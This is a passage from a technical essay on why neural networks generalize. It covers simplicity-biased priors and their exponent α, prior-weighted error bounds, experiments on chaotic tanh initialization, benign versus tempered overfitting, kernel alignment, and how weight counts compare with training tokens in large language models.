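however many labels there are. A 20-bit target in the seven-bit example has a prior probability of about 2^(−27) at α = 1. A prediction of 50 percent costs one bit, and anything below 50 percent for the correct label costs more. The learner can therefore be on the wrong side of 50 percent at most 27 times in all 128 inputs. At α = 0.5 the limit is about 76, and without any bias it is 128.

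*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) extends this bound to noisy labels and neural networks. With noisy labels, the bound also includes the labels' unavoidable uncertainty. For networks, the target's contribution to the bound becomes log(1/V), where V is the fraction of weight space in which the network's outputs stay close to those of some good predictor on every possible input. The bound also includes that predictor's own errors and a small term per example for the mismatch between its outputs and the network's.

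Unlike the PAC bounds, this bound doesn't assume that the inputs are drawn independently from one source, so it still holds if the inputs change after training. But it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. If it allows 1,000 bits of error for a target and 600 occur during training, the remaining 400 may all occur on a new kind of input.

Whether a network's prior resembles the prior over programs is an open question. Bushnaq guesses that programs can imitate networks with modest overhead, but doubts that every network architecture can imitate programs with similarly modest overhead. Polynomials, like networks, are functions with adjustable parameters, but there is little reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs.

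### A prior on a few complex functions would do as well

Each of these theorems bounds the error using the prior probability of the target, or of functions that agree with it on the data. Exponential simplicity bias combined with a simple target is one way to make that probability high, as the threshold for α showed, but the theorems hold for priors of any shape.

Suppose a prior gives probability 1/1000 to each of 1,000 functions, where each function is a table of 128 coin flips. Almost certainly, none of them has a short description. If the target is one of them, about ten labels are enough to single it out, compared with 27 for a 20-bit target at α = 1. After 64 random labels, the weighted bound limits the error to about 15 percent, compared with 34 percent for the 20-bit target. This prior has no simplicity bias, but it works better for its own targets than a prior that has one.

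The 1,000 functions are simple in a language that contains the list, since a ten-bit number picks out each one. But a language can be fitted to any prior in this way. If each function f gets a codeword of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits, α is 1 by construction. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that this makes bounds based on description length formally the same as prior-weighted bounds. The value of α is informative only if the language was chosen without looking at the prior.

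The no-free-lunch theorems describe the same tradeoff. Since prior probabilities add up to 1, a prior can make some targets more probable only by making others less probable. But the increases and decreases needn't be the same size for each target. Compared with a uniform prior over seven-bit functions, the prior with α = 1 makes a 20-bit target more probable by 101 bits and a 128-bit target less probable by only 7 bits.

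A prior can make the same lopsided trade in favor of functions that aren't simple. Suppose we put half of the prior on the 1,000 random tables and spread the other half evenly over all functions. Each table gains 117 bits, and every other function loses one. There is no mathematical reason to prefer a prior that favors simple functions to this one. The reason must be that simple targets turn up in practice and the tables don't. Valle-Pérez and Louis make a related point about averages. Even when a learner's prior matches its tasks, the guarantee is good only if those tasks come from a fairly narrow range.

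### Is there a theorem about simple functions at all?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explaining generalization by a preference for simple functions, and they include Mingard and colleagues among those who do this. In their reconstruction, researchers find a bias in the learner, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that preferring simplicity is good. Classical theory has a theorem that connects generalization with the low capacity of a class of functions. The newer accounts describe individual functions as simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with generalization, and they say that researchers now rely on the word "simplicity" instead of a theorem.

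They add that the classical theorem never required the functions to be simple. A small class of only complicated functions, such as the thousand random tables, gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. They quote Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that the simplicity of a class's members is "only incidental" to such arguments.

The best reply starts from the prior-weighted bound, which does apply to individual functions. Suppose functions are described in a language where no codeword is the beginning of another, and P(f) is 2^(−K), where K is the length of f's description in bits. If a function with a 5,000-bit description fits all 50,000 training labels, its test error is at most about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The proof requires only that the language was fixed before the data arrived and that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. It doesn't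 assume that the world is simple. The classical bound for a finite class is the special case in which all descriptions are equally long, so the two bounds are equally rigorous.

Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply. They point out that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. They cite Lotfi and colleagues, who justify this assumption by the large amount of structure in real datasets.

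The reply refutes the literal claim that no theorem links a single function's description length to its test error. But the theorem doesn't show that simplicity causes generalization, because it holds for every description language fixed in advance, including one built around a list of random tables. The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, since the theorem shows that a short function that fits many labels will generalize but doesn't explain why real labels have such a function.

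Classical theory leaves a similar question open. It guarantees that training error is close to test error when the class of functions is small, but whether the class contains a function with low error depends on the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge this but still see a difference, because keeping the class small is good advice for any task, whereas preferring certain functions helps only on suitable tasks. That is a fair criticism of Occam's razor as a general rule of method. It has less force against an explanation of why networks do well on photographs, because any such explanation needs some premise about photographs.

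The premise is that the labels people train networks on have high probability under those networks' priors. Applying the theorems to ordinary training also requires assuming that gradient descent picks functions roughly as the prior does. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to support the premise. They find the claim that the world itself is simple too sweeping, and they point out that the success of machine learning can't both be evidence for a simple world and be explained by it. They also consider that the way people collect and sort data may put simple patterns into datasets.

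Or the premise may hold only in particular domains. Batterman and Woodward attribute the success of networks on images to specific statistical regularities that images share. Teney and colleagues found that the bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but a poor match for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

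## What happens to generalization when the bias is weakened?

If networks generalize because their priors favor simple functions, then weakening this bias should make them generalize worse. Testing this requires a way to weaken the bias without changing much else, which the first experiments on the prior lacked.

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the prior of a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. In 100 million random draws of the weights, the probabilities of individual functions spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can show. They fell roughly exponentially with complexity K, as the upper bound 2^(−aK + b) predicts. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed this relationship.

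This made the bias look like a basic feature of networks, but it meant that Valle Pérez and colleagues could show only correlations. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 images from each of several datasets, after merging the ten classes into two. On MNIST the test error was 2.3 percent, and the PAC-Bayes bound they calculated from the prior was 14.4 percent. On CIFAR-10 the error was 32.0 percent and the bound 66.4 percent. The bound and the error rose together, but every network had a strong bias. As Mingard and colleagues later pointed out, some other property might have produced the good performance.

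### Weakening the bias with larger initial weights

Mingard and colleagues found that they could vary the bias by replacing ReLUs with tanh units. The tanh function is S-shaped. It is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve around zero and varied its standard deviation, called the spread here. (The actual standard deviation is the spread divided by the square root of the layer's width.)

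With a small spread, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. With a large one, most units sit on the flat parts of the curve, where a small difference between two inputs can flip a unit from −1 to 1. Each layer then amplifies the difference, which physicists call the chaotic regime. In their *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues analyze the extreme case of an infinitely wide and deep network with an unlimited spread. Its outputs on different inputs are independent coin flips, so every function has the same probability and α is 0.

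The prior of a ten-layer network over seven-bit functions was sampled 100 million times at each of several spreads from 1 to 8. At a spread of 1, the prior was very close to that of a ReLU network and followed the Zipf curve for α = 1. At larger spreads, the prior was flatter.

The networks were trained to fit 64 labels, from 1,000 random starts for each target, and their errors were counted on the other 64 inputs. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 8 did much worse than the one with a spread of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets, where a preference for simple functions doesn't help. Networks with intermediate spreads and different depths fit the same pattern, making larger errors the further they were into the chaotic regime.

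The two networks also erred in opposite directions. Mingard and colleagues examined three targets with Lempel-Ziv complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, on a scale where constant functions score 7. With a spread of 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas with a spread of 8, training typically found more complex functions.

### Why a factor of 10^25 is too little

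The level mass shows why the two networks differ so much. With a spread of 1, it is nearly flat, so a random draw is about equally likely to give a function of any complexity. With a spread of 8, almost all of the mass is on complex functions.

The second prior still has a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions turns up only about once in 34 trillion draws. The complex functions are so numerous that their total probability is much higher than that of the simple ones.

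Mingard and colleagues don't calculate α, but the factor of 10^25, or about 2^83, also gives a rough value for it. Most functions have descriptions close to 128 bits long, so the average probability is about that of a typical complex function. The prior therefore falls by a factor of about 2^83 as descriptions grow by about 128 bits, which gives an average slope α of 83/128, or about 0.65. With this α, each extra bit multiplies the level mass by about 1.27, and functions of 64 bits or fewer hold about one part in five million of the prior.

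This is only an estimate because the 10^25 is extrapolated. Simple functions are too rare at a spread of 8 to appear in 100 million draws, so Mingard and colleagues extended a fitted line to low complexities. They also checked a smaller system with five inputs, where the simplest functions do appear in the sample, and the level mass clearly grew exponentially with complexity there too.

By the earlier counting argument, guess and check with 64 labels should recover targets of up to about 26 bits at an exponent of α = 0.65, compared with about 57 bits at α = 1. At α = 0.95 the limit would be about 55 bits, which would be hard to tell from 57 in an experiment. The comparison between spreads of 1 and 8 therefore shows that a much weaker bias hurts generalization, but a domain of 128 inputs is too small to test the stronger claim that an α slightly below 1 also hurts it.

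### Removing the complex functions by hand

If the weaker network fails because too many complex functions are available to it, removing them should greatly affect an unbiased learner but have very little effect on a strongly biased one. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding every function above a complexity cap. They used 100 training labels, which left 28 free inputs and 2^28 (about 268 million) interpolators, few enough to list in full for the unbiased learner. For the networks, they trained thousands of copies and rejected those whose functions exceeded the cap.

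When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training labels. Error was lowest when the cap equaled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the cap. The finite-class bound predicts this, because the logarithm of the number of permitted functions also grows in proportion to the cap. The network with a spread of 1 rarely produced the complex functions that the higher cap allowed, so its error barely changed.

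The test could not cover low complexity caps for the network with a spread of 8, because in 10,000 samples that network never produced a function with a complexity below about 70. The other network never produced one above about 70.

### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict the complexity of the functions that training finds, using only the prior and the data. For each complexity K, they took the five functions closest to the target, averaged their probabilities (1−ε)^m of fitting m random examples, where ε is a function's error, and multiplied the average by the level mass:

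P(K given the data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1−ε)^m

The last factor depends on the target and the number of examples but not on the network. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak sharpens as m grows. Any difference between the predictions for the two networks therefore comes from their priors.

They compared these predictions with the networks that gradient descent produced, for the same three targets and for 32, 64 and 100 examples. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence between the two trained networks was 2.26, even though they capped it at 3 when the distributions didn't overlap. The divergence between prediction and result averaged 0.27 for one network and 0.28 for the other. Using the single closest function or the closest 50 instead of the closest five made little difference.

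The match is not exact. Mingard and colleagues ran t-tests and found that the predicted and observed means almost certainly differ in all but two cases. The prior predicts most of the gap between the two networks but misses some smaller effects. How well gradient descent matches random sampling in larger networks is a separate question.

### Images

Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two, five or ten layers of 200 tanh units, and spreads from 1 to 2.5, on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training continued until the networks fit every label. On both datasets, error grew with spread and depth, both of which push a network further into chaos. The plotted errors range from roughly 10 to 70 percent on MNIST and from roughly 56 to 68 percent on CIFAR-10.

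Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 percent, so even the worst of these networks generalized. On CIFAR-10, the errors span only about 12 points. A change of that size has more to do with how well a network generalizes than with why it generalizes at all, a distinction that Mingard and colleagues draw. However, the spreads in this experiment were modest, and the bias may still have been fairly strong at a spread of 2.5.

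Functions on images can't be listed and compressed the way 128-bit tables can, so their complexity was measured by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a nearby input the network classifies differently. This ratio estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. In 20,000 random draws of a ten-layer network, doubling the spread of the weights from 1 to 2 made functions with high ratios far more probable.

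They also made the MNIST target more complex by randomizing a quarter or half of the training labels. As with the Boolean targets, the network with the stronger bias had a large advantage on the clean labels, and the advantage shrank as the labels got noisier. They couldn't calculate the likelihood term for systems this large, so the prediction from prior and data remains untested on images.

### Is the prior really what changed the error?

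Changing the initial weights changes both the prior and the point where gradient descent starts. Gradient descent might do worse from large weights for reasons unrelated to the prior's bias toward simple functions. The best evidence against this comes from ReLU networks, whose priors hardly depend on the spread of the initial weights. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a reviewer asked how the error of these networks depends on that spread.

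The effect depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. With cross-entropy loss, which the main experiments used, ReLU networks generalized well at every spread of the initial weights, as expected if the spread matters only through its effect on the prior. With squared-error loss, large spreads made both ReLU and tanh networks generalize badly. The ReLU prior hadn't changed, so something else must have been the cause. Mingard and colleagues attribute it to scale. Squared error pulls the outputs toward fixed targets of +1 and −1, and networks that start with large weights then settle on solutions that separate the two classes by only a small margin.

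The size of the initial weights can harm generalization without any change in the prior, but this doesn't seem to happen in ReLU networks with the loss used in the main experiments. Unlike ReLUs, tanh units flatten out when their inputs are large, so large weights could still hamper the training of tanh networks in a way that experiments on ReLU networks can't detect. The prediction from prior and data is some evidence against this, because it takes no account of training and was still about as accurate for the spread of 8 as for the spread of 1.

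In an infinitely deep tanh network, the transition to chaos lies at a spread of exactly 1, and signals die out below it, which makes training hard. With ten layers the change is gradual, and the level mass stayed roughly flat below 1 and clearly departed from flatness only at about 1.5. Networks with a spread of 0.5 trained so slowly that some of their results are incomplete, but the available results closely match those for a spread of 1. Good generalization therefore doesn't depend on starting exactly at the transition.

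### Objections to the scale and the complexity measure

The harshest reviewer thought the paper was far below the journal's standard, mainly because nobody uses a ten-layer network with 40 units per layer on seven binary inputs. The authors compared their network to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnets that physicists use because it keeps the phenomenon they want to study. They argued that a network with 2^64 possible interpolators already poses the whole puzzle. They also reported similar results from an approximation to an infinitely wide network, with layers of 16,384 units and only the last layer trained, but the reviewer was not persuaded.

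An experiment added in response used 128 binary inputs, which have 2^128 possible settings. Ten-layer networks of width 256 were trained on 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 examples. The four targets were copying the first bit, the parity of three bits, the parity of all 128 bits, and random labels. According to the reply, networks with slightly larger spreads didn't generalize at all. According to the more cautious caption in the supplement, networks with spreads of 1 and 2 learned the easiest target, and with enough data even those with large spreads began to learn it.

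The counting argument can explain the effect of more data if functions count as different only when they differ on the training or test inputs. With 1,024 examples and 1,024 test inputs, half of this domain has labels, and a very simple target needs an α above about 0.5. With 16,384 examples the threshold falls to about 0.06. (This assumes that the prior on those inputs still has the form 2^(−αK).)

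Another reviewer questioned whether the puzzle was still open. Theorists can already calculate an infinitely wide network's test error from how well the target lines up with the functions the network learns most easily. The authors replied that such calculations predict the error but don't explain why the target and the network line up. They argued that explaining this requires considering the functions the learner could have found but didn't. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication.

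The value of α depends on the complexity measure, but the contrast between the networks doesn't seem to. Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures, the balance of zeros and ones in the output table and the length of a logical formula for the function. The priors differed in detail, but with each measure the chaotic network was much closer to random tables than the other network was. They concede that the Lempel-Ziv measure stretches the scale for the most complex functions, and that nobody had compared such measures on image datasets.

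### Complexity as the length of a formula

A complexity measure tied directly to the weights would be less arbitrary. Mingard (2025) builds a small network with such a measure in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*. Each hidden unit checks one clause, such as "the first input is 1 and the third is 0", and the output is 1 if any clause holds. Together, the clauses form a formula. A first-layer weight of 1 requires an input to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 places no condition on it, so the number of nonzero first-layer weights equals the number of conditions in the formula. A function's complexity is the number of conditions in its shortest formula, which is also the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can produce it.

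Mingard drew the weights of a four-input version 100 million times. All but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions appeared, and the constant functions were the most common. But functions with equally long formulas could have very different probabilities. The formula for the parity of k out of n inputs needs k × 2^(k−1) conditions, and the negative logarithm of the function's probability grows in proportion to k × 2^(n−1), so the negative logarithm per condition is proportional to 2^(n−k). For functions that output 1 on only a few input combinations, this ratio is proportional to (4/3)^n/n, which grows much more slowly as inputs are added.

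The simplest parity copies one input. Its formula has one condition regardless of the number of inputs, but each added input roughly squares the function's already small probability. So no single α describes this network, even though simple functions are on average far more probable than complex ones.

In this model, training can also strengthen the bias that comes from the initial weights. Weight decay, a common technique, penalizes large weights during training. In this network, the penalty is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, so it is larger for longer formulas. To a good approximation, it multiplies the probability of each interpolator by e^(−λK), where λ is the strength of the penalty and K is the length of the interpolator's shortest formula.

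Mingard trained seven-input versions of the network with a method that samples interpolators by their prior probability, with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the network learned to copy a single input perfectly from 64 examples. On the parity of four inputs, test accuracy was 89 percent without weight decay and 100 percent with it, and the network trained with weight decay found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. The benefit did not extend beyond these tasks. Without weight decay, accuracy on the parities of six and seven inputs never rose above chance, and more data lowered accuracy on the seven-input parity.

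The experiments with different spreads of initial weights may apply only when training leaves the weights near their initial size. Mingard notes that strong weight decay could move a network from the chaotic regime toward the ordered one, and its initial prior would then be the wrong one to use. Valle Pérez and colleagues had a related problem in 2018. The weights of their trained networks had a variance about ten times smaller than their calculations assumed, and with the measured variance their bounds rose above 50 percent.

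*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves more generally that minimizing the size of a network's weights amounts to minimizing description length. The proof requires looped networks that can run any program, and the networks in these experiments can't do that.

### Does an exponent below 1 always leave errors?

In the thesis, Mingard also measured α directly by sampling the priors of fully connected, convolutional, transformer and graph networks on sets of 20 and 100 inputs. Apart from the few most probable functions, a function's probability was close to a constant divided by its rank, which corresponds to α = 1. The sample covered all of the roughly one million functions on 20 inputs, but only a tiny fraction of those on 100. For 100 inputs, the size of the constant suggests that the pattern continues beyond the sample, because an exponent of 1.1 would have made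 the constant seven times as large.

An exponent of 1 doesn't guarantee generalization, because the order of the functions matters as well as the exponent. Mingard describes a prior in which the outputs on every pair of inputs are equally correlated. This prior follows the same power law, but it is bad for learning because it contains no information about which inputs resemble each other.

Mingard then raised the spread from 0.75 to 5 in a ten-layer tanh network of width 1,024. The fitted exponent fell below 1, and test accuracy on a two-class version of MNIST also fell. This extends the Boolean result to a larger network with a measured α.

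A theorem in the thesis goes further, stating that any α below 1 leaves a nonzero test error however large the domain is. The setting is guess and check, with labels on a fixed fraction q of the inputs. The proof ranks the target first and the other functions by how closely they agree with it, and Mingard treats this as the best case for the learner. The test error ε then satisfies

ln(1/ε − 1) = α × ln(1/((1−q)ε) − 1)

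The equation balances two effects. Moving away from the target, there are more and more functions that fit all the labels, but each has a lower rank and so a lower probability. At α = 1, the loss of probability always outweighs the gain in numbers, so the error goes to zero. Below 1, the gain in numbers wins at first, and the learner usually ends up some distance from the target. Solving the equation gives these errors:

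| Exponent α | Test error with half the inputs labeled | Test error with one input in 100 labeled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | practically 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | practically 0 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 46% |
| 0.65 | 18% | 49% |

However, a different order would be better for the learner, because this one gives high probability to functions that are almost right, which are the hardest to rule out with labels. Suppose the target comes first and all other functions follow in random order. The target then has a prior probability of about 2^(−(1−α)N), so the learner finds it once there are more than (1−α)N labels, as in the original counting argument. With half of a large domain labeled, a learner with α = 0.9 then makes no errors, compared with the 0.2 percent error rate in the table.

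So the theorem doesn't hold for every prior with α below 1. The equation describes priors whose probable functions cluster around the target. Real networks may well have such priors, since changing one output of a simple function lengthens its description only slightly. A learner with such a prior and a weaker bias can end up with a function that is wrong on a few inputs instead of one no better than guessing.

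## Can a weaker bias suffice when the data do part of the work?

The counting argument for an exponent near 1 relies on three worst-case assumptions about wrong functions: each one errs on half of all inputs, its prior probability depends only on its description length, and there are far more of them than the labels can rule out. Several accounts of generalization reject one of these assumptions. Each uses some feature of the data to explain part of the generalization that the counting argument attributes to the prior.

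An explanation that relies partly on the data may need less bias, or it may only move the bias elsewhere, such as into the choice of features. One way to tell is to change the target while keeping the learner and inputs fixed. If the learner still generalizes, it needed little bias, but if it fails, it had a strong bias that happened to suit the original target.

### Complexity that does no harm

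Suppose a tenth of the training labels are wrong. An interpolator has to reproduce the wrong labels too, and because they follow no rule, it can't have a short description. Yet some interpolators of noisy labels approach the best possible test error as the training set grows, which statisticians call benign overfitting. This contradicts the premise that a complex function which departs from the target must be wrong on half of all inputs.

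Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, separates the noise that a trained model retains from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. In one example, each input has a useful feature with eight possible values and 16 random bits that carry no information. The feature determines the label, which then flips with a probability of 10 or 20 percent. Even the best predictor is wrong 15 percent of the time. Nikolaou proves that every interpolator retains exactly the same amount of label noise, which here is about 2,437 bits for 4,096 examples. The test errors of five learners are nevertheless very different:

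| Learner that fits nearly all the noisy labels | Test error above the unavoidable 15 percent |
|---|---|
| Memorize and smooth | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbor | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 points |

The nearest-neighbor rule copies the label of the closest training input, so each prediction is about as noisy as a single label. The best learner in the table memorizes the training labels and returns them for inputs in the training set. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the useful feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so a test input is almost never in the training set.

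That learner was given the useful feature in advance. If the label depended on one of the 16 random bits instead, its majority votes would do no better than guessing. It can be complex and still generalize because the part that makes the predictions has a very strong bias.

### How linear regression hides noise

In linear regression, the learner doesn't need to be told which features are useful. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and when there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent finds this solution if all weights start at zero.

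The result depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. An illustrative dataset could have 1,000 examples whose inputs have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.0001 in each of a million others. The true rule uses only the ten high-variance directions.

The weak part of each example consists of a million small numbers and is almost exactly at right angles to the weak part of every other example. The solution can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak part to the weights, which hardly affects its predictions for the other examples. A new input is also nearly at right angles to these additions, so the additions for all 1,000 labels together contribute only about 0.1 percent of the noise variance to its prediction. Another 1 percent comes from noise that ends up in the ten strong directions, as in ordinary regression.

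Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the test error. Here σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples and k is the number of strong directions. R is the effective number of weak directions, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. In the illustration, k/n is 0.01 and n/R is 0.001. If 2,000 weak directions shared the same total variance, n/R would be 0.5, and the noise would do real damage. Having many more weights than examples is therefore what makes the noise harmless.

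The sum of the variances must also be small compared with n, or the weak directions distort the true rule. In the illustration, they shrink its ten coefficients by about 9 percent. Meeting either of these two conditions makes the other harder to meet. With infinitely many directions and fixed variances, only a narrow range of cases meets both. For example, if the variance of direction i falls as 1/i^a, possibly with a logarithmic factor, a must be exactly 1, and the logarithmic factor must be just large enough to keep the sum finite. The range is much wider when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

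If the true rule instead uses one of the weak directions, the same solution recovers about a thousandth of it. The learner is strongly biased toward rules that use the strong directions, so it generalizes only if those directions predict the target. This bias comes from the inputs and from keeping the weights small. It has little to do with description length, because "use direction 500,000" is also a short description.

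Sterkenburg and colleagues describe later work that splits such a solution into a simple component that predicts well and a spiky component that fits the noise. They count this as another appeal to a bias toward simple functions.

### Most interpolating networks are only partly protected

Overfitting is not always benign. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) call it catastrophic if test error is no better than guessing, or grows without limit in regression, and tempered if the error settles above the best possible value but stays better than guessing, or finite in regression. They trained a large image network on pictures of animals and vehicles, with some of the labels flipped, until it fit every label. The more labels they flipped, the more errors the network made on correctly labeled test images, and a larger training set didn't remove these errors.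 When they stopped training before the network fit the noise, its error came close to the best possible.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove a similar result for guess and check. They study deep networks whose weights and units take only the values 0 and 1. A small teacher network produces the labels, and each label then flips with probability ε. As the training set grows, the error of a random interpolator on new noisy labels approaches 2ε(1−ε), as long as the network has far fewer neurons than training examples. The smallest network that fits all the labels has the same error in the limit. If ε is 10 percent, this error is 18 percent, compared with 10 percent for the teacher itself. The interpolator disagrees with the teacher's clean labels on about 10 percent of new inputs.

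The proof shows that noisy labels still have a fairly high prior probability. Some of the network's neurons can copy the teacher while others memorize the flips. Memorizing takes about 0.47 weights per example at ε = 10 percent, which is close to the theoretical minimum for 0/1 weights. As in Buzaglo and colleagues' noiseless case, switching off surplus neurons lowers the log prior probability by an amount that grows with the number of those neurons, not the number of weights. The training labels therefore have a prior probability of roughly 2^(−0.47m). The PAC-Bayes bound then limits the error to about 28 percent, even if the flips depend on the inputs.

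Description length may explain why the damage spreads to new inputs. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and 10,000 training labels, 1,000 of them wrong. A function that follows the true rule except on those 1,000 inputs needs about 11,400 extra bits to list them. A pseudorandom pattern that flips the labels of a tenth of all inputs, and happens to match the errors in the training set, needs only about 4,700. At α = 1, such patterns have about 2^6,700 times the weight of the list. A simplicity bias therefore favors functions that also get a tenth of new inputs wrong over one that is wrong only on the mislabeled training inputs.

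Label noise also raises the exponent the counting argument requires. If the simplest functions that fit the labels need an extra 0.47 bits per label to encode the noise, each label contributes only about half a bit of evidence for the true rule. With a million inputs, 10,000 labels and a 1,000-bit target, the required α rises from 0.991 to about 0.996. Benign overfitting explains how an interpolator can generalize despite noise, but it gives no reason to think a weaker simplicity bias would suffice.

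Whether overfitting is benign also depends on factors unrelated to the target's complexity. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) surveys results in which two-layer networks overfit benignly when the number of input dimensions exceeds the square of the number of examples, but show only tempered overfitting in one dimension. It also reports that overfitting in one-dimensional networks with the smallest weights is tempered under one measure of error and catastrophic under another. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* reports that whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

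### Targets that lie in the directions learned first

In another account, a function's prior probability depends on more than its description length. The best-developed version concerns kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new input by comparing that input with each training input. The similarity measure, called the kernel, determines a list of patterns, or directions, each with a strength λ. In many common kernels, slowly varying patterns are strong and rapidly varying ones are weak. Any target is a weighted sum of these patterns. Infinitely wide neural networks can behave exactly like kernel regression, so theorists use it to model them.

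Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the expected squared error when the model fits all n labels exactly:

error ≈ E₀ × (sum over i of (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²)

Here v_i is the amount of the target that lies in direction i, and σ² is the noise variance. L_i, the learnability of direction i, is λ_i/(λ_i + κ), where κ is set so that the learnabilities sum to n. The strong directions account for most of that sum. The factor E₀ is n/(n − sum of L_i²), and it measures how much the error grows from fitting the noise and the parts of the target that the learner hasn't learned.

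For example, if λ_i is 1/i² and there are 100 examples without noise, κ is about 0.00025 and E₀ is about 2. A target entirely in direction 10 has a learnability of 0.976, and the learner's error is about 0.1 percent of the target's variance. For a target entirely in direction 1,000, the learnability is 0.004 and the error is almost twice the target's variance, which is worse than always predicting zero. Both targets are single patterns that are easy to describe, but they differ in how well they align with the kernel's strong directions.

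When gradient descent trains such a model, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to that direction's strength, so direction 10 takes 100 times as long to learn as direction 1. In networks, the tendency to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias.

These strengths fall only as a power of i, which may look like a much weaker bias than an exponential one. But the power law applies to the strengths and not to the probabilities of functions. Kernel regression gives the same predictions as averaging over a prior in which each coefficient v_i follows a bell curve with variance λ_i. The probability density of a whole function under this prior is proportional to

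exp(−½ × sum over i of v_i²/λ_i)

The sum is the square of the function's norm, a measure of its size that counts weak directions more heavily. With λ_i = 1/i², one unit of direction 1 contributes 1 to the sum and one unit of direction 10 contributes 100. The densities therefore differ by a factor of e^49.5, or about 3 × 10^21, even though the strengths differ by a factor of only 100. So a prior can fall exponentially in the squared norm while strength declines only polynomially.

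Neither decline gives a value of α, because the norm doesn't measure description length. A sine wave with a frequency of 1,000 takes a few words to describe but has a very large norm. A sum of the first hundred patterns with small random coefficients has a small norm but a long description. A kernel's prior therefore assigns some targets far less probability than 2^(−K) and others far more.

A steeper decline in strength can even increase the error on noisy data. Mallinar and colleagues find that if λ_i falls as 1/i^s, this error settles at s times the noise variance. For the kernels that correspond to wide ReLU networks, s is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. If d were 35, a figure the literature gives for the effective dimension of CIFAR-10, the error would exceed the noise variance by only about 3 percent. The Gaussian kernel favors smooth functions much more strongly, and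 its strengths fall faster than any power of i. Its error grows without limit if it has to fit every noisy label. A small penalty on the size of the solution prevents this by letting the model miss the noisy labels slightly.

Alignment therefore replaces one strong bias with another. It makes better predictions for particular targets than description length does, but the target must lie in directions the learner already favors, and if it moves to direction 1,000, the learner no longer generalizes.

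### When there are more data than the weights can hold

The remaining premise is that there are more wrong functions than the labels can rule out. The limited precision of a network's weights caps the number of functions it can compute. This cap hardly mattered for the small Inception network, which had about 1,000 bits of weights per training label, but it matters much more for language models.

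A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from the same year, has about 8.2 billion weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K2 can compute at most 2^(16 trillion) functions, and Qwen3-8B at most 2^(131 billion).

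As a rough illustration, suppose each token rules out half of the remaining wrong functions, as a binary label does. The threshold for α then depends on the ratio of bits in the weights to tokens in the data. The table leaves out the target's length.

| Network | Bits in the weights | Training labels or tokens | Bits per label or token | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception on CIFAR-10 | 53 million | 50,000 | about 1,060 | 0.999 |
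| Kimi K2 | 16 trillion | 15.5 trillion | about 1 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 billion | 36 trillion | 0.004 | no bias needed |

Neither language model is overparameterized by the definition used here, because neither could fit its training data if the tokens were random. A random token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries about 17 bits, so Kimi K2's data would contain more than 260 trillion bits, over 16 times as many as its weights can hold. The original puzzle was why a network that could have memorized its training labels learned a general rule instead, but these models could not have memorized all their data.

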